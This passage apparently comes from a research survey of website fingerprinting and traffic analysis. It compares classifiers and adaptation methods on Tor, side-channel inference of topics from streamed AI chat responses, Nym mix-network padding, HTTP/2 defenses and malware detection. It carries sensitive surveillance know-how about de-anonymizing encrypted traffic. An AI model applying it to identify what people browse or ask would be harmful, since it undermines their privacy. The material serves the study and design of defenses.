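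A classifier can therefore resist padding, a change of network or the aging of websites without resisting the others. RF is the strongest of these classifiers against padding and does well with old training data from the same place, but it fails completely on a distant network. DF transfers well between Australia and Canada but loses more accuracy than RF when traffic is padded or training data is old. Holmes, built for incomplete traces, also fails on a distant network. A laboratory ranking under FRONT or WTF-PAD is a poor guide to which classifier an observer should prefer in practice.

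### Adapting to a new network or a later date

Training on several networks is the simplest remedy, but the observer may not know which networks its targets use. Four recent proposals reduce the need for labeled traffic that matches the target's network and time period.

*Swallow* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) changes the classifier's input to a representation designed to look the same under different network conditions, and alters the training traces to imitate such conditions. With five labeled traces per site from the new network, its accuracy was on average 17.5% higher than that of the best earlier classifiers. That advantage didn't carry over to a rival group's test. In October 2026, the SCSM paper by Deng and colleagues reported that Swallow averaged 52% on four older datasets with ten labeled traces per site, compared with 83% for their own classifier and 68% for RF, which had no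 pretraining. Those datasets differ in their sites and dates as well as their networks, so the test goes beyond what Swallow was designed for.

Jansen's CellShift lets an observer train on real traffic from an exit relay by changing the timestamps in each trace to show what a guard would have recorded. Tor clients confirm receipt after every 31 data cells, and CellShift uses the time each confirmation takes to estimate the circuit's round-trip time.

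Suppose a round trip between the client and the exit takes 120 milliseconds and crosses six links, three in each direction, at about 20 milliseconds each. The guard is two links from the exit, so a cell going to the client passes the guard 40 milliseconds after leaving the exit, and a cell from the client passes it 40 milliseconds before reaching the exit. If the exit sends cells at 0, 10 and 20 milliseconds and receives cells at 50, 60 and 70, the client's three cells pass the guard at 10, 20 and 30, and the exit's three pass it at 40, 50 and 60. The order of directions changes from − − − + + + at the exit to + + + − − − at the guard, so even a classifier that ignores time would receive a different input.

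CellShift can also make several copies of each trace with different delays and congestion levels taken from the same dataset, which teaches a classifier to ignore differences between circuits. Classifiers trained this way were 4 to 14 points more accurate on scripted traffic than those trained with existing methods, and 5 to 25 points more accurate on real users' traffic. In an open-world test with 380 classifiers, each for one site, median recall rose by 42 points and median precision by 26.

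Jansen had no labeled traffic from real users at a guard, because the guard can't see the destination. The real-user test traces are exit recordings that CellShift converted to estimate what the guard would have seen. In separate tests on scripted traffic, the converted traces resembled true guard traces more closely than the original exit traces did. Some of the measured gain may still depend on the training and test data having gone through the same conversion.

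Proteus, the method that Deng, Zhang and colleagues propose, adapts an existing classifier while the observer is using it. It needs only the unlabeled traffic that the observer is trying to classify:

1. It adjusts the network until the old and new traffic have similar distributions inside it, using maximum mean discrepancy, the same distance that helped to justify RF's input.
2. It makes the predictions more confident while keeping them spread over different sites.
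3. It picks the predictions most likely to be right, treats them as labels and trains on them.

The loss in the second step is the average entropy (uncertainty) of the individual predictions minus the entropy of the average prediction, so training favors predictions that are confident but not all the same. For example, with two sites, the classifier might give site A 90% on one trace and site B 90% on another. Each prediction has an entropy of 0.33, and their average, 50% for each site, has an entropy of 0.69, so the loss is −0.37. If both predictions were 90% for site A, the two terms would be equal and the loss would be zero.

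In the test between Singapore and Europe, adaptation raised RF's F1 score from 21% to 82% in Germany and from 17% to 85% in the United Kingdom. DF gained less, from 47% to 56% and from 50% to 62%, so RF again became the better classifier. In the test after 270 days of aging, Proteus raised RF's score from 60% to 82%.

The gain depends on what the unlabeled traffic contains. RF's accuracy improved by 4% when that traffic covered only 40 of the 102 monitored sites, and by 30% when it covered 100. The second step also assumes that visits are spread over many sites, which is more realistic for a balanced test set than for one person's browsing. With unmonitored sites included, Proteus still raised RF's F1 score after 270 days from 37% to 74%.

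ResAware, which Fan and colleagues tested on their Chrome recordings, uses information that the observer has only during training. When the observer loads a page itself, it can decrypt its own traffic and list the files that the page requested, with their types and sizes. A page's files change less than its packets do. A "teacher" network trained on these lists still had an F1 score of 89% after 150 days. The observer then trains an ordinary traffic classifier to match both the correct labels and the teacher's probabilities, which reflect similarities in how sites are built.

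This training raised Var-CNN's F1 score from 73% to 81% after 150 days and from 83% to 87% across five other countries. RF's score after 150 days improved by less than 2 points, and that of AWF, the smallest network, fell slightly. On test traffic disguised by proxy protocols, Var-CNN averaged 39% accuracy in its original form, 55% after adaptation with Proteus and 69% with both methods. In the open-world test after 150 days, Var-CNN recognized 27% of monitored visits at a false-positive rate of 1%, up from 22%. At r = 100, that rate produces one false alarm per monitored visit, so at most 21% of the alarms would be correct.

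### Scripts and people

All of these remedies except CellShift were tested on page loads produced by scripts, but people scroll, click, log in and leave before a page has finished loading. Song, Mekala and colleagues (2026), in *Redefining Website Fingerprinting Attacks with Multi-Agent LLMs*, measured the effect of this difference on 20 modern, interactive sites that 30 people browsed. Nine classifiers trained only on scripted traffic all scored under 10% on the human traffic, where random guessing would score 5%.

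The researchers then had language-model agents browse the same sites, with each session following an invented user's habits. Classifiers trained on the agents' traffic reached accuracies in the 80% range on human traffic, and the agents' traffic cost a third to a fifth as much to collect as human traffic. In an open-world test with 40 unseen sites, adding the agents' traffic to the human training data halved the loss of accuracy. All nine classifier designs failed when trained on scripted traffic and recovered when trained on realistic traffic, which suggests that realistic training data matters more than a better design.

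Part of the difference may be that people visit pages the classifiers weren't trained on. Deng, Zhang and colleagues trained classifiers on home pages and tested them on 17,739 subpages of the same sites. RF's F1 score fell from 89% to 45% and DF's from 77% to 31%. Proteus raised RF's score only to 55%, a much smaller recovery than it achieved across countries. An observer can learn to correct for a slow connection but can hardly infer an article's traffic pattern from a home page.

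Shadbeh and colleagues defend the use of scripted visits in their tests. They argue that a script and a person send the same request for a page, and that Tor Browser deletes cookies when it closes and gives users similar browser settings. They also point out that many sensitive pages, such as guides for protesters, are static. This is a good argument for the task they tested, a single load of a known page. It doesn't cover the interactive sites that Song and colleagues chose, and Shadbeh and colleagues acknowledge that their recordings leave out dynamic pages.

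### Padding on live networks

The Australian and Canadian experiment, the Tor aging tests and the GTT23 test all used ordinary Tor traffic with no added defense against website fingerprinting. They show how classifiers perform on real networks with real background traffic, but they don't measure how well any padding scheme works under those conditions.

Deng, Zhang and colleagues ran FRONT on the live network and tested classifiers that had trained only on simulated FRONT traffic. Adapting the classifiers to the live traffic with Proteus improved the F1 scores of RF, ARES, Tik-Tok and DF by 48% on average. Such a large improvement suggests that simulated and live traffic differ enough to hurt a classifier, although the recordings may differ in other ways too. An observer who can record the real program in use doesn't have this problem, as was the case in the live tests of TrafficSliver and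 Surakav in earlier sections.

The Proteus tests also combined aging with simulated WTF-PAD. After 270 days, adapting RF with Proteus raised its F1 score by a relative 56%, so its score before adaptation was at most 64%, since no score can exceed 100%. In the 2023 comparison, RF identified 96.6% of fresh traces under the same scheme. Padding that has little effect on an up-to-date classifier may therefore accompany a large loss in an outdated one, though RF had already fallen to 60% by then without padding.

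Tor uses much less padding than these experiments do. Its variant of WTF-PAD covers only onion-service circuits, and a guard can recognize the padding Tor sends on a single link, so neither disguises an ordinary page load from the guard. Conflux splits page loads but adds no padding. obfs4, Tor's usual disguise for users in censored countries, hides that someone is using Tor. It isn't designed to hide which site they visit, but it does change the traffic. Classifiers trained on undisguised traffic gained 66% on average when Proteus adapted them to obfs4.

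In 2024 the VPN provider Mullvad introduced an optional feature called DAITA (Defense Against AI-guided Traffic Analysis), which gives all packets the same size and uses the Maybenot framework to insert dummy packets. None of the live tests described here included it. The closest evidence is a simulation of randomly generated padding machines by Pulls and colleagues, in which the best classifier still reached 94% against padding without delays. The simulation used Tor traffic and assumed an observer who could generate unlimited examples from the same settings, so the result is a reason for caution about padding-only designs, but it doesn't measure how well DAITA works.

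## Results beyond Tor: AI chat, mix networks and malicious traffic

Tor's fixed-size cells hide how much data each packet carries, while most other encrypted traffic leaves packet sizes visible. Experiments outside Tor therefore show which findings depend on fixed-size cells.

### Streamed answers from AI chat services

A chat assistant generates its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most services stream them to the user as the model produces them, one or a few per message. The usual encryption adds the same number of bytes to every message, so differences in length remain visible. If the fixed part of each message takes 180 bytes, messages of 183, 186 and 182 bytes carry tokens of 3, 6 and 2 characters. According to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), an attack based on such lengths reconstructed 27% of responses and inferred the topic of 53%.

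In *Whisper Leak*, Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tried the easier task of recognizing one sensitive topic. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and sent each one 100 times to 28 commercial models. They also asked up to 11,716 unrelated questions once each, and recorded the size and arrival time of every encrypted message. They trained three kinds of classifier (decision trees, a recurrent neural network and an adapted language model) and tested them on versions of the question that weren't in the training data.

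The researchers measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, roughly the precision averaged over all levels of recall, and put random guessing at 50%. The best classifier scored at least 97% on 17 of the 28 models and between 71% and 94% on the others. Across all 28, the recurrent network averaged 89% using message sizes alone, 71% using times alone and 90% using both. Message size therefore carries most of the signal, and making messages equal in size would remove much of it.

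McDonald and Bar Or also projected what would happen if the observer saw 10,000 other conversations for each one on the topic. For 17 models they report 100% precision at 20% recall. These figures are fragile. For four of the 17, precision falls to 10.5% at 50% recall, which is what a single false alarm in about 2,340 background conversations would produce:

0.5 / (0.5 + 10,000/2,340) = 10.5%

A precision of 100% therefore means that the classifier raised no false alarms in a test too small to measure the false-alarm rates that matter at a ratio of 10,000 to 1. McDonald and Bar Or themselves advise reading the result conservatively.

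### What padding and batching achieve for chat

The researchers tested three protections. The table gives percentage scores for GPT-4o mini, which they chose because it was easy to classify and hard to protect.

| Protection | Without | With |
|---|---|---|
| Random text added to each message | 97.5 | 92.9 |
| Five tokens in each message | 98.2 | 94.8 |
| Dummy messages at random times | 98.1 | 93.3 |

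Dummy messages cut the size-based score for Grok 3 mini from 90.0% to 72.1%, but they doubled or tripled the traffic and did not lower the score for Gemini 1.5 Flash. Sending tokens in groups of five removed most of the risk for most of the models tested. However, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models already sent about 4.4 tokens per message, and the classifiers still scored 99% on them.

Random padding protects an answer weakly because the answer has many tokens. If the service adds between 0 and 15 random characters to each message, the padding on one message has a standard deviation of about 4.6 characters, which hides the token's length well. The standard deviation of the average padding over 100 messages is only 0.46, so the observer can still detect a one-character difference in average token length. Padding also doesn't change the number of messages or their timing.

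McDonald and Bar Or notified the providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI deployed fixes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October, while some other providers declined or never replied. OpenAI adds random text to each streamed message, and Microsoft's Azure service copied this, according to Microsoft's announcement of the research, *Whisper Leak* (2025). Microsoft considers the remaining risk on Azure no longer practical. The published test behind that judgment, shown in the first row of the table, covers one classifier and one topic. On another model, McDonald and Bar Or found that scores kept rising as they collected more training traffic.

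The older attack, which reconstructs answers from token lengths, is ineffective now that several providers pad or batch their messages, according to *SkillWatermark* (2026). Recognizing a topic requires less detail, and many services had no padding when Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) surveyed seven common ways of deploying chat applications in *NetEcho*. Only one of the seven had full protection. OpenAI padded its web chatbot but not the interface that other companies use to build their products. Zhang and colleagues' classifiers, trained on about 10,000 medical and 10,000 legal samples, identified the topic about 90% of the time.

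Techniques that speed up a language model can also reveal information. In speculative decoding, the system guesses several tokens ahead and keeps the correct guesses, so the number of tokens sent at each step depends on the text. Schneier on Security's *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs* reproduces the abstract of a study in which an observer tried to identify the user's prompt among 50 candidates. Across four versions of the technique, accuracy ranged from 78% to 100% when randomness in the answers was set low, and from 24% to 99.6% when it was set high. Random guessing would be correct 2% of the time.

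### Which features identify a model or a task

Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, asked which features of chat traffic matter most. They sent 60 prompts to ten open models, 100 times each, and trained a random forest to recognize the model from 168 traffic statistics. They then retrained it on each group of statistics alone, and again on everything except that group.

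| Statistics | Accuracy with only this group | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|
| All | 95.7 | – |
| Bursts | 94.2 | 86.3 |
| Packet sizes | 87.8 | 95.8 |
| Timing | 66.5 | 95.7 |
| Total volume and direction | 30.2 | 96.3 |

The random forest does almost as well with burst statistics alone as with all the features, and removing any other feature group does not hurt its performance. Pouryousef and colleagues confirmed this without the random forest by estimating information leakage, as Li and colleagues did for Tor. The sizes of response bursts leaked 3.02 of a possible 3.32 bits. On Tor, packet totals are among the most informative features because they follow the size of the page. In AI chat, the length of an answer depends mostly on the question, while the way the service splits the answer into messages hardly changes.

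Pouryousef and colleagues found that rewording the prompts lowered accuracy from 93.2% to 69.5%, and changing the randomness setting lowered it to between 75.0% and 88.8%. They didn't test padding. Their classifier had learned from one fixed configuration, so part of the drop probably comes from unfamiliar traffic, as when researchers train a Tor classifier on undefended traffic and test it on padded traffic.

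They also recorded groups of AI agents working together, and identified which of ten kinds of task a group was doing 85% or 86% of the time. An observer who saw only one agent's traffic still reached 66.5% accuracy when the agents all talked to one another and 78% when a central planner directed them. As with traffic splitting, a partial view reduces accuracy but may leave much of it. With all packet sizes and data volumes removed, the classifier still reached between 54% and 59%, so padding the sizes alone would not hide the task.

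### Delay and cover traffic on Nym

Nym is a mix network, a system that sends each packet along its own random route and delays it at every relay. Its packets are all 2,413 bytes, so its traffic resembles Tor's more than chat traffic does. Each packet passes through three relays, which each hold it for a random time averaging 50 milliseconds. The user's client sends packets at random intervals averaging 20 milliseconds, using a dummy whenever no real packet is waiting. It also sends a separate stream of dummies. By default, replies from websites have neither these random sending intervals nor dummy packets.

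Jollès, Wicky and colleagues (2026), in *Website fingerprinting on Nym*, loaded ten pages from each of 79 sites, twenty times each, and trained the Tik-Tok classifier to identify the site. Its F1 score was 0.94 on Tor, 0.87 on a small Nym network the researchers ran, and 0.69 on the live Nym network. The score was lower on the live network partly because its relays are spread around the world and about 5% of packets had to be sent again, which scrambled their order. Pages took about 13 times as long to load on the live network as without Nym.

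The researchers then varied the settings on their own network, using 58 sites. Overheads in the table are relative to loading the page directly.

| Setting | F1 score | Extra loading time | Extra data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tor, no padding | 0.95 | 279% | 54% |
| Nym, no relay delay, no dummies | 0.91 | 88% | 116% |
| Nym, 50 ms relay delay, no dummies | 0.97 | 313% | 113% |
| Nym, 100 ms relay delay, no dummies | 0.98 | 564% | 131% |
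| Nym, default | 0.87 | 378% | 354% |
| Nym, replies also sent at random intervals | 0.64 | 1,266% | 790% |

Longer relay delays helped the observer. With no delay, replies to one request arrive while the browser is sending the next, and small changes in the network alter the packet order from visit to visit. An average delay of 100 milliseconds at each of three relays in each direction makes a reply take about 600 milliseconds longer. Requests and replies then form separate groups, and their order stays the same on every visit.

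This agrees with the Tor results, where delays protect the user when they even out the sending rate. Nym's relays delay each packet independently to make it harder to match packets entering a relay with those leaving it, but an observer next to the user doesn't need to match them. Dummy packets from the client did disturb the packet order, but the incoming traffic still showed the page's surges.

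Jollès and colleagues simulated other schemes on the recordings made without dummies. Tik-Tok's score was 0.87 against WTF-PAD and 0.63 against FRONT, almost the same as the 0.86 and 0.65 they measured on Tor. Their own scheme, WTF4Nym, makes the entry gateway send fake incoming bursts modeled on real ones. It lowered the score to 0.39 with 422% extra data. Another new scheme, POISS-OFF, sends traffic at a steady average rate in both directions while a page loads, and rounds the duration up to a multiple of seven seconds. It lowered the score to 0.06 with 806% extra data and 732% extra loading time.

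The figure for WTF4Nym probably makes the defense look stronger than it is. Tik-Tok was trained on only twelve visits per page, and the researchers didn't test RF, which did best against padding on Tor. WTF4Nym delays no packets, and on Tor a classifier trained on enough freshly padded examples regained almost all its accuracy against defenses of that kind. POISS-OFF hides the sending rate, so it should hold up better. WTF4Nym also offers no protection against the gateway operator, who knows which packets are dummies.

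The work by Jollès and colleagues also casts doubt on some older open-world results. The usual way of choosing monitored and unmonitored pages from the page list in Mathews and colleagues' recordings made the task too easy. When they corrected this choice, the open-world score on their own Nym network fell from 0.83 to 0.61.

### Ordinary web traffic and HTTP/2

HTTP/2, the web protocol version that carries about 60% of browser traffic, can pad each frame (the unit in which it sends data) by at most 255 bytes. This hides little, since an average image on a BBC page is about 197 kilobytes. In *Understanding the Privacy-Preserving Potential of HTTP/2 Against Webpage Fingerprinting*, Cebere, Kumar and colleagues (2026) therefore built protections mainly from other HTTP/2 features, which let a client request decoy content, reorder its requests, send small test messages and limit how much data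 the server may send at once.

The observer in these tests knows from the network address which site the user is visiting and tries to identify the page. The researchers copied 100 pages from each of five sites and replayed each page 500 times between their own client and server. Without protection, several of their five classifiers reached F1 scores of at least 0.9 on every site.

The researchers chose each scheme's settings using 100 visits per page, then measured protection on a new set of 500 visits. The table gives the best classifier's F1 score. H2PC, the researchers' own client-side scheme, combines the features above and surrounds real downloads with decoys.

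| Site | FRONT, 100 visits | FRONT, 500 visits | Tamaraw-like, 500 visits | H2PC, 500 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 0.18 | 0.54 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| BBC | 0.59 | 0.89 | 0.24 | 0.51 |
| Reddit | 0.34 | 0.88 | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| Udemy | 0.39 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| Wikipedia | 0.07 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.70 |

FRONT looks strong in the first column and weak in the second, probably because the classifiers had more training traffic in the second, though further tuning may also have contributed. On HTTP/2 as on Tor, classifiers need many examples to overcome random padding, so a test with little training traffic overstates how well it protects.

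The HTTP/2 client version of Tamaraw works best on most sites but is much less effective than the original is on Tor. The operating system decides when packets leave, so an HTTP/2 client can't impose a constant rate and can only slow the server down in steps. This version of Tamaraw added a median of 370% to the downloaded data and 100% to loading time. H2PC added between 130% and 330% to the data and at most about 50% to loading time.

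To look beyond their five classifiers, Cebere and colleagues also estimated information leakage with the methods of Li and colleagues and of Veicht and colleagues, and took the larger estimate. They converted it into an effective number of pages among which the observer can't decide:

K* = 2^(log₂ 100 − estimated leakage)

The researchers acknowledge that the measure isn't a guarantee, because both estimators can miss information. In their own results for FRONT on Wikipedia, K* is 27.7, yet the right page is among the best classifier's top five guesses 70% of the time. Even if those five pages were equally likely, and the other 95 were equally likely among themselves, the remaining uncertainty would be 4.5 bits, or about 22 pages, so the true number must be lower than the estimate.

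How well a server-side defense works depends on which servers apply it. A page on an ordinary site arrives over connections to several servers, and an observer can examine each connection separately. When Cebere and colleagues applied a Tamaraw-like scheme only to Amazon's main server, the best classifier still scored 1.00. Applying it to the server that delivers most of the images cut the score to 0.26, and applying it to every server cut it to 0.08. Tor combines all of a page's connections into one stream of cells, so it has this problem only when the client splits its traffic.

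The benchmark doesn't show whether RF's time slots would help outside Tor. Cebere and colleagues kept RF's network but not its packet counts, because counts would discard the sizes of HTTP/2 packets. RF's network and Holmes's did best against the heavier schemes, while k-FP did best against the lighter ones. A matrix that counts bytes in each slot would keep both size and coarse timing, but they didn't try one.

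Defenses outside Tor can also change packet sizes in transit. Xie, Li and colleagues present one called Securitas in *Defending against Traffic Analysis Attacks with Flexible In-Network Obfuscation*. It uses a learned mixture of splitting and inserting packets, and it runs in network equipment such as switches, so it doesn't rely on changes to the browser or the website.

### When the observer protects the network

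A company that looks for malware in encrypted traffic is also an observer, but the sender is an intruder. The earlier tests on botnet traffic, in which certificates helped to flag disguised connections, are an example. The methods are much the same as on Tor, but the change in roles affects how to interpret the results.

A company facing a new malicious program may have no examples of the program's traffic to train on. Its detector is then like a Tor classifier trained only on undefended traffic, and padding usually defeats such classifiers. Accuracy after retraining matters once the company has captured a sample.

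The detector has an advantage over an observer of Tor because obfuscation can itself look suspicious. If all users of a network send at a constant rate, the pattern reveals nothing about any of them, but a single office computer that does so stands out.

Malicious connections are rare, so even a low false-positive rate can make most alarms false, as with rarely visited pages on Tor. Obfuscation that forces the company to accept a higher false-positive rate increases the share of alarms that are false, even if recall stays the same.

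*Detecting Shadow AI*, which covers finding AI agents that employees run without permission, cites a classifier that recognizes individual agents from encrypted traffic with an F1 score of 0.866. According to the paper, this approach requires a recording point on the network path and a trained model for each agent and provider, and it produces a probability that doesn't identify the program or the user. On computers it controls, a company can also use a rule that looks for a program that contacts an AI service and then opens a command shell. Padding wouldn't affect such a rule, because the rule doesn't use packet sizes or timing.
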